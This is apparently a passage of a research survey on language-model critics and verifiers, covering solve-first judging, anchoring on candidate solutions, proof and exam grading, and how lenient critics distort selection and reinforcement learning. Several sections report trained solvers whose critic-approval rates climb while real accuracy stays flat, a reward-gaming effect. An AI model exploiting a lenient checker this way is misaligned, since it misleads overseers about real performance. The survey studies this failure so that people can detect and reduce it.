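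Gozel concludes from the 0.719 that the nine copied prompts use a method that doesn't work, which seems too harsh. Telling a critic to solve the problem first may help if it has room to reason, as it seemed to help GPT-4 in Zheng and colleagues' small test. But Lin and colleagues' results with a similar prompt showed that the instruction is not enough to make a critic reliable.

### A second critic, and programs

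Zhou repeated the mathematics test with Llama-3.1-8B as the critic. As an ordinary critic, it accepted 65 percent of right solutions and 57 percent of wrong ones on the full test set. When it committed to its own answer first, it accepted about 95 percent of right solutions and 3.5 percent of wrong ones. Both kinds of mistake became much rarer, so the benefit isn't limited to one family of models.

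The benefit was smaller in programming. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and a critic chose one program per problem from those it approved. Zhou then took the share of problems on which the critic had approved a program and subtracted the share on which the chosen program passed hidden tests. A gap of zero would mean that the critic approved programs about as often as they were correct.

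| Qwen3 critic | Gap, ordinary critic | Gap after sketching its own solution | Gap after writing its own full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.588 | 0.637 | 0.664 |
| 4B | not reported | 0.308 | not reported |
| 8B | 0.378 | 0.227 | 0.231 |
| 14B | not reported | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Committing to its own solution first reduced the 8B critic's gap by 0.15, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.24. The smallest critic did slightly worse, and its own solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou concludes that committing helps every critic that can solve the task, but the 4B and 14B critics have no baseline. Their results show only that critics that solve more problems have smaller gaps.

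Even the best critic approved far too many programs. Two correct programs are rarely identical, so the critic cannot check for a match and has to judge whether the candidate does the same thing as its own solution. In making that judgment, it can be lenient or read carelessly, which the matching rule had prevented in mathematics.

### When the critic's own answer is wrong

When a critic solves the problem first, its own errors replace the candidate's as the main source of mistakes. In September 2026, Gozel found that this approach can both help and harm, in a test with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote short Python programs and Claude Opus 4.8 was the critic. Each run produced 96 programs over 12 rounds, and the two highest-scoring programs served as examples for the next round. Half of a program's score came from tests used in the search, and half from the critic. Gozel counted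 a program as wrongly approved if it scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed a set of hidden tests.

In the solve-first condition, Opus wrote its own solution to each task before scoring began, and this was the standard for all the programs. The table shows the number of wrongly approved programs in each of two runs.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Solve-first critic |
|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals that overlap or touch | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 |
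| Converting written durations to numbers | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 |

On the first task, the faulty programs merged intervals that do not touch, turning (1, 2) and (3, 4) into (1, 4). As an ordinary critic, Opus identified the line of code responsible and correctly described what it did, but cited it as a reason for a perfect score. It had misunderstood the task in the same way as the program's author. When Gozel had Opus solve the task three times, it succeeded only once, and its failed attempts contained versions of the same misconception.

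The two perfect results for solving first were therefore partly luck. Gozel recorded Opus's committed solution in only one of the two runs, and it was correct. Since Opus usually got this task wrong, it could easily have committed a faulty program and then approved others with the same fault. A critic that solves a task only once will judge every candidate by any mistake in that solution. Solving it several times and keeping the most common answer would reduce the risk from occasional mistakes, but not from mistakes the critic makes most of the time.

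On the duration task, Opus failed all three attempts. Its committed program accepted badly written durations it should have rejected, and the solve-first critic wrongly approved more programs than the ordinary critic did. In one run, the final programs averaged 0.99 in the search but passed only two-thirds of the hidden tests, exactly the score of Opus's own program. In the other run, the programs recovered almost completely. Gozel tested only four tasks, and on two of them the programs were correct from the start. The test therefore shows that solving first can backfire, but not how often.

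Teams can check for this problem in advance by having the critic solve a sample of tasks with known answers. Gozel's check of Opus took 12 attempts and cost about 15 pence. In the same check, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, unexpectedly solved the interval task in all three attempts. As an ordinary critic, Haiku wrongly approved only 4 of 96 programs on that task, so a model's general strength is a poor guide to whether it can judge a particular task.

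### How good a solver does the critic have to be?

Lin and colleagues studied a less strict form of blind solving with their 11 critics. Each critic first answered the question alone. In a separate prompt, it then received the candidate solution, along with its own earlier answer as a reference solution, and instructions to solve the question again, compare all the answers and give a verdict. The critic could therefore accept a candidate that disagreed with its earlier answer.

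The partial correlation between solving a question and judging an answer to it rose by about 0.35 on average. It rose by about 0.26 on GSM8K, 0.29 on MMLU-Pro and 0.52 on the writing comparisons, where some critics reached correlations above 0.9.

The higher correlation between solving and judging shows that critics used their own answers, but it does not by itself show that they judged better. In the writing comparisons, a critic has to say whether a model picked the better of two replies. Suppose ties are impossible and the critic accepts the model's pick only if it matches the critic's own. Whatever the model chose, the critic's verdict will then be right if its own pick is right and wrong if its own pick is wrong. Solving and judging would be perfectly correlated even if the critic picked replies at random.

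The critics' scores are better evidence of improvement. On MMLU-Pro questions that the critic had solved and the answering model had not, scores rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. But on MMLU-Pro as a whole, the critics judged better with their own answers as references only if they could solve more than about half the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ for other sets of questions.

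A hypothetical example shows why there is a threshold. A critic judges 100 right and 100 wrong solutions. With an ordinary prompt, it accepts 90 of the right ones and rejects 50 of the wrong ones, giving 140 right verdicts. Now it compares answers instead, and it can solve a share g of the problems in each group. It accepts 100g of the right solutions. It rejects the wrong solutions to the problems it can solve, and also those where its own wrong answer is different from the candidate's. If that happens in 80 percent of the remaining cases, the total number of right verdicts is:

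100g + 100[g + 0.8(1 − g)] = 80 + 120g

This is more than 140 only if g is above 0.5. If the ordinary critic gave 160 right verdicts, g would have to be above 0.67, so a critic that is better at judging must also be better at solving before comparison helps.

The main drawback of comparison is that the critic rejects more right solutions. In this example, a critic that can solve 40 percent of the problems would reject 60 of the 100 right solutions, compared with 10 under the ordinary prompt, although it would catch 88 of the wrong ones instead of 50. That may suit a team that can tolerate discarding good work, but it is unacceptable for marking a student's exam.

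### Right answers with bad reasoning, and proofs

A critic that compares only final answers cannot detect a right answer reached by a wrong method. For example, a student might simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6 in both numbers. The answer is correct, but the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. A critic that independently works out 1/4 and compares only the answers will still accept the solution. This matters most in education and when people want to reuse the method on other problems.

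A critic can't check a proof by comparing final answers, because the problem states the conclusion and every attempted proof ends with it, including the wrong ones. The critic can write its own proof first and use it as a reference solution, but two valid proofs of the same theorem may have no steps in common. A difference between them is therefore not evidence of an error, and the critic still has to judge each step on its merits.

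For such tasks, a solve-first critic must know the right answer and also use its own solution to find a fault in someone else's.

### Finding the wrong step with a correct solution at hand

Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested whether critics can find the first wrong step in a solution when they also have a correct reference solution. They tested six models on two sets of step-by-step solutions containing errors. One set had 1,002 solutions to school-level word problems from GSM8K, with about six steps each. The other had 2,077 solutions to harder problems from the MATH benchmark, with about 13 steps each. People had marked the first error in every solution.

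The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the problem and the student's solution. The second added the benchmark's reference solution, and the third replaced that reference with a corrected version of the student's own solution. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models found the first wrong step.

| Model | School problems: no reference | Reference solution | Corrected student solution | Harder problems: no reference | Reference solution | Corrected student solution |
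|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Picking a step at random would succeed 18 percent of the time on the school problems and 10 percent on the harder ones. The models did much better in most cases, but even with a correct solution in the prompt, they missed more than a third of the errors on the school problems and about half or more on the harder ones. Llama 3.1 405B could solve 92 percent of the school problems by itself, so the mathematics was not the main obstacle.

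A reference solution can be hard to compare with the student's because it may take a different route. In one problem about the number of kitchens in a space station, the reference had three steps and the student's solution had six. The student also introduced an unknown, x, that the reference did not use, and the two solutions shared no intermediate result until the student's fourth step. A critic comparing them would see that the final answers differ but could not easily tell where the student went wrong.

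Srivatsa and colleagues therefore added a step before the search for the error. The model receives the problem, the reference solution and the student's solution, and corrects the student's mistakes with as few changes as possible, keeping the student's method and layout. In a second prompt, the model compares the original with the corrected version, and the first place where they differ in substance should be the first error. In the kitchen problem, the corrected version shows that the student correctly worked out the number of kitchens in each part of the station but never calculated the total.

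This helped weaker models most. Llama 3 70B rose from 49.5 percent with the reference solution to 61.3 percent with the corrected version on the school problems, and from 24.1 to 33.0 percent on the harder ones. GPT-4o gained only 1 point on the school problems, and LearnLM, which Google trained for teaching, gained almost nothing on either set. Some of the improvement may come from the extra work of rewriting the solution, since the researchers did not compare rewriting with another task of the same length.

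The method also requires a correct reference solution. Cheng and colleagues found that having a model rewrite a wrong draft without a reference usually helped less than filtering out the draft's bad steps. A solve-first critic could use its own answer as the reference, but if that answer was wrong, it would rewrite the student's solution to reach the same wrong answer.

Srivatsa and colleagues also found only a weak association between whether a model could solve a problem and whether it could locate the error in a student's solution. Similarity between the reference solution and the student's work up to the first error was a much better predictor of whether the model could locate that error. When a student had misunderstood the question, models tended to place the mistake later than it occurred, perhaps because the steps that follow from a misunderstanding can be sound.

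All the solutions in this study contained errors and the models only had to locate them, so the study could not measure false acceptance or false rejection. But one model's failures look very much like anchoring. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which its developers trained to solve mathematics problems, did worse with its own corrected version of the student's solution than with no reference, because many of its corrections were wrong. About 70 percent of those that the researchers checked were right, compared with more than 93 percent for most of the other models.

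In one example, Qwen2.5-72B-Math copied the student's first wrong step unchanged into its correction, although it did that step correctly when it solved the problem alone. The correction then made new errors, gave several contradictory values for x, and ended with the same answer as the reference solution.

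## Using critics to train models and select solutions

When a critic wrongly accepts a single solution, the team can correct the mistake by checking the solution again. Such mistakes are harder to correct when the critic's verdicts decide which solutions the team keeps or which ones a model learns from, because selection favours any solution the critic accepts, including wrong ones.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 solutions, of which 50 are right, 40 contain obvious errors and 10 contain plausible errors. The critic accepts 80 percent of the right solutions, 5 percent of those with obvious errors and 80 percent of those with plausible errors. A team then trains the model until its next 100 solutions have the same mix as the accepted ones.

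| Solutions | Round 1, written | Round 1, accepted | Round 2, written | Round 2, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 | 80 | 64 |
| Obvious errors | 40 | 2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Plausible errors | 10 | 8 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Share that is wrong | 50% | 20% | 20% | 17% |

The first round of selection helps a lot and the second hardly at all. After the first round, the same critic's false acceptance rate rises from 20 to 65 percent, because most of the errors it could catch are gone. However many more rounds the team runs, at least one in six of the remaining solutions is wrong. If the critic accepted 90 percent of the plausible errors instead of 80, the ratio of plausible errors to right solutions would grow by an eighth in every round, and the errors would outnumber the right solutions after 14 rounds. When the team first measured that critic's false acceptance rate, it would have been only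 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for the original critic.

False rejections do less damage to selection. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, prove this when a model makes many attempts at a problem and a critic picks one. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the pick is right approaches the critic's precision, the share of its acceptances that are right. If half the attempts are right, and the critic accepts all of them and 20 percent of the wrong ones, the limit is 83 percent. A critic that rejects 90 percent of right solutions but never accepts a wrong one would need about 20 attempts to find one it accepts, compared with two for a critic that makes no mistakes, but its pick would always be right.

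The limit is much lower on hard problems. If only 5 percent of attempts are right, the same critic picks a right solution 21 percent of the time. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern when they grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one. Human experts judged 28 percent of the accepted solutions wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35 percent after three or four, and 49 percent after five to eight. Some of the solutions judged wrong may have reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a critic, found errors in only 12.6 percent of the solutions in the last group.

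When Qwen3-1.7B chose among 16 of its own programs in Zhou's programming test, 29 percent of the chosen programs worked, only slightly more than the 27 percent for programs picked at random. Choosing also widened the gap between the share of programs the model approved and the share that worked, from 20 to 59 percentage points.

### Random and systematic mistakes in training

In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes several solutions to the same problem, and training makes those with above-average scores more likely. If the critic gives 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", right solutions score higher than wrong ones by an average of:

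J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

For critic A from the opening section, which accepts 40 percent of wrong solutions and rejects 5 percent of right ones, J is 0.55. According to a theory described in *Checking the Checkers*, when a critic's mistakes are random, the model learns at a speed proportional to J and learns nothing when J is 0. Some models tolerate a lot of random error. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent when the rewards were reversed on 40 percent of the training questions, and to 75.9 percent when none were reversed. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30 percent were reversed.

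An anchored critic makes systematic mistakes, tending to accept the same kinds of wrong solution every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic with a perfect checker that they had altered to make various systematic mistakes. False rejections only delayed learning, while false acceptances sometimes stopped it early and sometimes destroyed the model's ability. In the worst case that *Checking the Checkers* reports from this experiment, the model ended up solving 0.6 percent of the problems, compared with 85.6 percent with the unaltered checker. The initial false acceptance rate did not predict the outcome.

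But persistent false acceptances can also be nearly harmless. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks, using either the roughly three tests supplied with each task or about a hundred stricter ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet the model trained with strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks, and the data make a difference above 0.75 points unlikely. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that only the weak tests had accepted and found that almost half were wrong, so the small difference was not because the strict tests had misjudged good programs.

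The share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. This result covers models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 400 steps with a set of tests as the checker. It may not carry over to critics, because a language model has weaknesses that a fixed set of tests does not.

### Training with an ordinary critic and with blind solving

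In Zhou's July 2026 experiment, training Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts as an ordinary critic raised its approval rate on school-level word problems from 71.6 to 93.8 percent, while its accuracy went from 20.9 to 20.2 percent. A team that saw only the critic's scores would have thought the model was nearly perfect.

The size of this illusion depends on how often the solver is wrong:

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × false acceptance rate − accuracy × false rejection rate

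Zhou had kept accuracy low by restricting the solver's reasoning. In a single run where the solver could reason at length, its accuracy started at about 84 percent. After training, the critic still accepted 54 percent of the solver's wrong answers, but the gap between the critic's approval rate and the solver's accuracy was only 8.6 points.

Zhou then repeated the training with blind solving as the reward. Across three runs, the critic accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the solver's accuracy still did not improve.

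A second test used Gemma 3 12B as the solver and the ordinary critic, while Qwen3-4B did the blind solving. The table shows percentages before and after training in the three runs that tried both approaches.

| Run | Ordinary critic: approved | Right | Blind solving: approved | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2 → 81.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 21.1 | 24.2 → 21.1 |
| 2 | 65.6 → 86.3 | 24.2 → 23.4 | 24.6 → 25.8 | 24.2 → 25.8 |
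| 3 | 65.2 → 59.8 | 24.2 → 23.0 | 24.6 → 23.1 | 24.2 → 23.1 |

The ordinary critic's approval rate rose in two of these runs and in one of two further runs, so the inflation is common but does not always occur. With blind solving, the approval rate stayed almost equal to the true accuracy.

Changing the critic from Gemma to Qwen does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B accepted 62 and 64 percent of the wrong answers from the first two runs when it worked as an ordinary critic. But the blind solver could also reason for up to 2,048 tokens, compared with 256.

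Neither critic made the solver more accurate, but this is weak evidence against blind solving as a way to teach mathematics. When Zhou rewarded Qwen3-4B for matching the real answer key, its accuracy rose by only 3 points. The training was short, and the solver had to give its answer before writing any working, so even a perfect critic could not have taught it much.

### Selection that settles on the critic's mistake

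Gozel's September 2026 experiment used Claude Opus 4.8 as the critic and relied on repeated selection, without any training. The best two programs in each round served as examples for the next, so a mistake by the critic could spread to later rounds.

On the interval task, where the solve-first critic never wrongly approved a program, both of its runs ended with fully correct programs, while both of the ordinary critic's runs ended with faulty ones. On the duration task, where Opus's own solution was wrong, both of the ordinary critic's runs recovered and ended with fully correct programs. The solve-first critic's runs ended with average scores of 0.958 and 0.667 on the hidden checks. Opus's own solution also scored 0.667.

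The comparison could favour the wrong program, because a program with the same fault as Opus's solution agreed with it and one without the fault did not. Once both examples for the next round had the fault, new programs were likely to have it too.

The exact match at 0.667 is weaker evidence of this than it seems. The task had three hidden checks, so a program could score only 0, 0.333, 0.667 or 1, and two faulty programs could easily get the same score by chance. One of the checks also tested for something the task had not asked for, and without it both scores are 0.5.

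The case for selection settling on the critic's mistake therefore rests on one run of one task, and the other run mostly escaped.

Zhou's blind-solving critic also made mistakes, but these mistakes probably did less harm because they were spread over many problems instead of affecting every candidate solution for a single task.

### Reward models that solve first

A reward model is a critic trained to supply the reward when another model is trained. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained reward models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to choose the better of two responses. They prompt the model to first classify the task as ordinary conversation or reasoning. For a reasoning task, the model writes its own solution with both responses in view, then compares the responses with that solution. Training rewards only the final choice.

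The researchers tested parts of this method on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a test for reward models. Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain, raising accuracy from 86.3 to 94.4 percent. Accuracy was 94.2 percent when the model was also told to write criteria before judging, and 96.3 percent when the step that sorts the tasks was added. None of these comparisons removes only the instruction to solve first, so they do not show how much it contributes.

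In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the solving step. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write its own solution and then choose between two responses. Half the reward was for a correct solution and half for a correct choice. They also trained versions with only one of the two rewards. The second column of the table covers only problems that the model could solve.

| Rewarded for | Wrong choices on problems it could solve | Accuracy on all questions with a definite answer |
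|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 37.3% | 56.7% |
| Right solution only | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| Right choice only | 30.4% | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | 65.5% |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse critic, so practice at solving does not by itself teach a model to use its solution when judging. Rewarding both the solution and the critique worked best. However, a model that isn't rewarded for a correct solution can still write one, so this comparison does not show what would happen if the model skipped the solving step. The versions of the model may also have differed in which problems they could solve, which would make the second column harder to compare.

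Even the best version chose the wrong response on 21.1 percent of the problems it could solve. Guessing between two responses is wrong half the time, so a model would have the same error rate if it guessed on 42 percent of these problems and judged the rest perfectly. For the untrained model, the equivalent share is 75 percent.

In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the untrained model failed in this way. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The untrained model solved this correctly on its own. As a critic, it approved a response that halved the 4 and answered 2 + 2 = 4, and it rejected the response with the right answer. After training, it first worked out that the answer was 10 and then chose the correct response.

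Sun and colleagues report that models generally solve problems less well while judging than while working alone. Anchoring would cause this, but the longer and more complicated task might too.

### Training critics to find errors

Some of the leniency in trained critics may come from their training data. Agrawal and colleagues point out that in PRM800K, a widely used set of solutions with a label for each step, 73.1 percent of the steps are right but only 14.2 percent of the solutions are right throughout. A critic trained to label single steps can therefore do fairly well by calling most of them right. They instead trained a critic on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that followed the same beginning. On a test of step-by-step judging, this reduced the false acceptance rate from 69.3 to 47.1 percent, which is still high.

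Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared training models to solve problems with training them to judge solutions. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. One version of each model earned rewards for correct answers, and the other for correctly judging its own solutions, half of which were correct. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

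| Model size | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training in judging helped all three models, while training in solving helped only the largest. The largest model got almost the same result from both kinds of training, so training in judging may have only a small advantage for larger models.

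These percentages do not separate false acceptances from false rejections. A model that labels every solution correct earns only half the possible reward when half the solutions are wrong, so the training may have made the models less lenient without making them much better at locating errors.

A second test is better evidence that the models learned to deal with errors. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the early steps to include mistakes, and asked each version of the model to continue. The version trained to judge reached the right answer clearly more often than the other two, and training in solving helped only slightly. To succeed, a model had to recover from the mistakes and finish the problem, so a general readiness to say "wrong" would not be enough. But all the reasoning in the test contained mistakes, so the test cannot show whether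 the model trained to judge also abandons correct steps, as GPT-OSS-20B did after fine-tuning to discard wrong drafts.

Models trained to judge solutions solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them. Across six sets of problems, the judging models averaged 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 percent, from smallest to largest, compared with 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 percent for the solving models. The largest judging model also used about a quarter as much text to reach its answers as the largest solving model.

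## Evidence from grading proofs, student work and code

In controlled experiments, critics often accepted plausible errors on problems they could solve by themselves. If anchoring matters in practice, critics that grade real proofs, exam answers and programs should do the same. Many give flawed work too many marks, but others reject a lot of good work. Few studies of this grading record whether the critic could solve the problem unaided. Without that information, a high mark for a wrong solution is consistent with anchoring but doesn't establish it.

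### University proofs

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write proofs for 272 problems at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts marked the proofs from 0 to 1 and passed those that scored at least 0.9. Seven critics then marked the same proofs, using marking guides that the experts had revised.

The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. The table compares three of the critics. The false rejection rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick are calculated from the published pass rates.

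| Critic | Proofs passed | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 1.67 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 1.30 | 1.32 |

Llama accepted almost twice as many flawed proofs as DeepSeek-V3, but it was nearly as good at telling sound proofs from flawed ones (d'). The two models differ mostly in leniency (c). GPT-5.2 Pro was the best of the three at telling the two kinds of proof apart, but even with a neutral threshold it would accept about 20 percent of the flawed ones. Some of the flawed proofs that were accepted were close to passing, since a proof that the experts scored at 0.75 counts as flawed.

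The critics were not lenient in every field. On the scale from 0 to 1, Llama scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 too high on average, while Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs 0.15 too low. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept proofs that leave out standard steps, whereas the critics mark such proofs down.

Differences in the share of flawed proofs across fields could produce a similar pattern. Suppose a critic accepts 40 percent of flawed proofs and rejects 10 percent of sound ones in every field. If 70 percent of the proofs in a field are flawed, the pass rate there will be 25 percentage points too high. If 5 percent are flawed, it will be 7.5 points too low. The models often failed in combinatorics, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved only 27.3 percent of the problems, and rarely failed in complex analysis.

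Some critics tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, though the correlations were weak (about 0.16 for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max). Typesetting, like a label naming an expert author, can make a proof look authoritative without making it more correct. GPT-5.2 Pro did not show this tendency.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model that both wrote and graded proofs. It proved 86.4 percent of the problems, so the grades it gave other models' flawed proofs of those problems would be a good test of anchoring, but the main results do not list those grades separately. The high false acceptance rates could therefore come from anchoring, leniency or an inability to follow the mathematics.

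### Olympiad proofs and what the critic is given

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing the role of unaided solving in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote proofs for 145 competition problems, and experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers then varied what the critics saw besides the problem and the proof. The table shows each critic's average error in marks, which is positive if it marked too high and negative if it marked too low.

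| Critic | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.92 | 0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 1.03 | 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.58 | 2.45 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

A correct proof alone hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, just as critics often failed to locate students' errors even when they had a correct solution. The marking scheme helped much more, partly because the experts had used the same one. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference solution and a newly written scheme, its average error was 1.16 to 1.20 marks, compared with 0.96 with the original scheme and 1.33 with no scheme. More than half of the original scheme's benefit therefore came from its being the one the experts had used.

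Ma and colleagues also compared o3's marking with how well it had proved the same problems itself. On problems where o3's own proof had earned 2 marks or fewer, o3 without help gave proofs 1.4 marks too many on average. On problems where its own proof had earned at least 5, it gave 0.9 marks fewer without help than with both aids. So o3 was too generous mainly on problems it could not solve, as we would expect if the cause were inability or shared errors.

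This comparison doesn't rule out anchoring. Problems that o3 could prove probably had better proofs to mark, including o3's own, which made up a third of the set. Ma and colleagues also don't separately report o3's marks for flawed proofs of those problems.

The researchers' best critic, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with both aids and combines the marks. It gave 10.8 percent of proofs over one mark too many and 12.2 percent over one mark too few, so it was not generally biased toward acceptance. The researchers read 50 solutions that it had misgraded and found that those it marked too generously often had an impressive structure around a false or unproved claim.

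In one proof, for example, Gemini used an elaborate "height function" to order certain paths but never checked that the paths did not cross or that the ordering was consistent. The argument needed both. ProofGrader rewarded the proof's overall structure and technical vocabulary. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 claimed that an expression was never negative, although simple counterexamples exist. ProofGrader tended to treat such false claims as true but poorly justified, and gave partial credit for invalid arguments.

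ProofGrader could also be too harsh about an early mistake. DeepSeek-R1 began one solution with wrong equations, then started again and found a valid proof. Human graders judged the final argument, but ProofGrader marked the solution down for the abandoned attempt. A wrong solution can therefore affect a critic's mark even when the critic does not accept it as correct.

### Olympiad grading in October 2026

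Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, controlled the errors more closely. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should cost particular marks, producing 48 solutions. They measured agreement between critics and experts by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

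O is how often the expert gives mark i and the critic gives mark j. E is how often this would happen if the two marked independently, with each giving every mark as often as they actually did. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Each disagreement is weighted by the square of its size, so a disagreement of four marks counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

Two experts agreed with each other at 0.76. None of the 14 critics tested on these solutions reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and marking scheme. Without those aids, the best critic reached 0.53. These results may understate what models could do at the time, because stronger models than those in the main comparisons were already available.

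With both aids, Kimi K2.5 overmarked by an average of 2.24 marks out of 7, Qwen3.5-27B by 1.73 and Gemini 3 Pro by 1.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash undermarked by 0.69. Inability to prove the theorem doesn't explain the generous marks well, because each flawed solution was an altered version of a correct one and the critic had a correct one for comparison. But the critic still had to understand how much each change mattered.

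Removing a critic's aids can also change it from generous to harsh. In a test on solutions with errors inserted by a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, with long reasoning turned off, gave 1.54 marks too many with both aids and 3.40 too few with neither. Its harshness without the aids suggests that seeing a finished proof does not always pull a critic toward acceptance.

Ospanov and colleagues made three critics grade less generously by having them consider every possible mark. The critic writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7. It then rates how fair the justifications are, returning most often to those that look promising or that it has rarely examined. The table compares this method with taking the most common mark from 16 ordinary attempts.

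| Critic | Average excess, most common mark | Average excess, considering every mark | Agreement, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.15 | 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.38 | 0.34 | 0.45 → 0.63 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.81 | −0.98 | 0.30 → 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.64 → 0.66 |

The method may work because it stops a critic from settling on its first impression. It may instead make a generous critic stricter by requiring it to argue for low marks, which would raise agreement by correcting a general bias. The main results do not include proofs the critics wrote unaided, so we cannot tell from them whether the original generosity came from anchoring.

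### Noticing an error but giving too many marks

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *RealMath-Eval* that critics could find the errors in an exam answer and still deduct the wrong number of marks. They tested four critics on 224 real high school exam answers to 14 problems, giving them the reference answer and the marks for each step. For comparison, the critics also marked 224 answers to the same problems written by smaller language models.

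| Critic | Exact mark, student answers | Wrong by 2 or more marks, student answers | Wrong by 2 or more marks, model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human grader gave the same mark as the first on 82 percent of a sample of 50 student answers, and the two never differed by 2 marks or more.

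One student had to simplify a trigonometric function and prove an inequality about it, but replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, twice the correct value of sin 2x. Gemini 3 Pro identified this as a major error but gave the answer 11 marks out of 14, while the experts gave it 2. Gemini had awarded marks for later steps that followed properly from the mistake, a common practice in exams. The experts did not, because those steps concerned the wrong function.

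In another answer, a student found the right condition for a sequence to be geometric, meaning that each term is a fixed multiple of the one before, but checked only the first three terms. When adding up the terms 4ⁿ⁻¹ + n, the student left out the first power of 4, and the resulting formula gives 0 for the sum of one term instead of 2. Gemini pointed out both errors but gave the answer 10 marks out of 14, while the experts gave it 5.

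These are scoring failures because Gemini had found the errors that should have lowered the mark. If the student's work had distorted Gemini's own calculation, Gemini would probably have repeated the mistake or missed it. A clear rule about when later steps can still earn marks might help in these cases, but having Gemini solve the problem first would not help much.

It is uncertain how common this kind of failure is. Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers that Gemini misgraded by at least 2 marks. They attributed 26 of the disagreements to how serious an error was, 20 to logical gaps and 18 to skipped steps or unusual presentation. Gemini may have overlooked some of the logical gaps.

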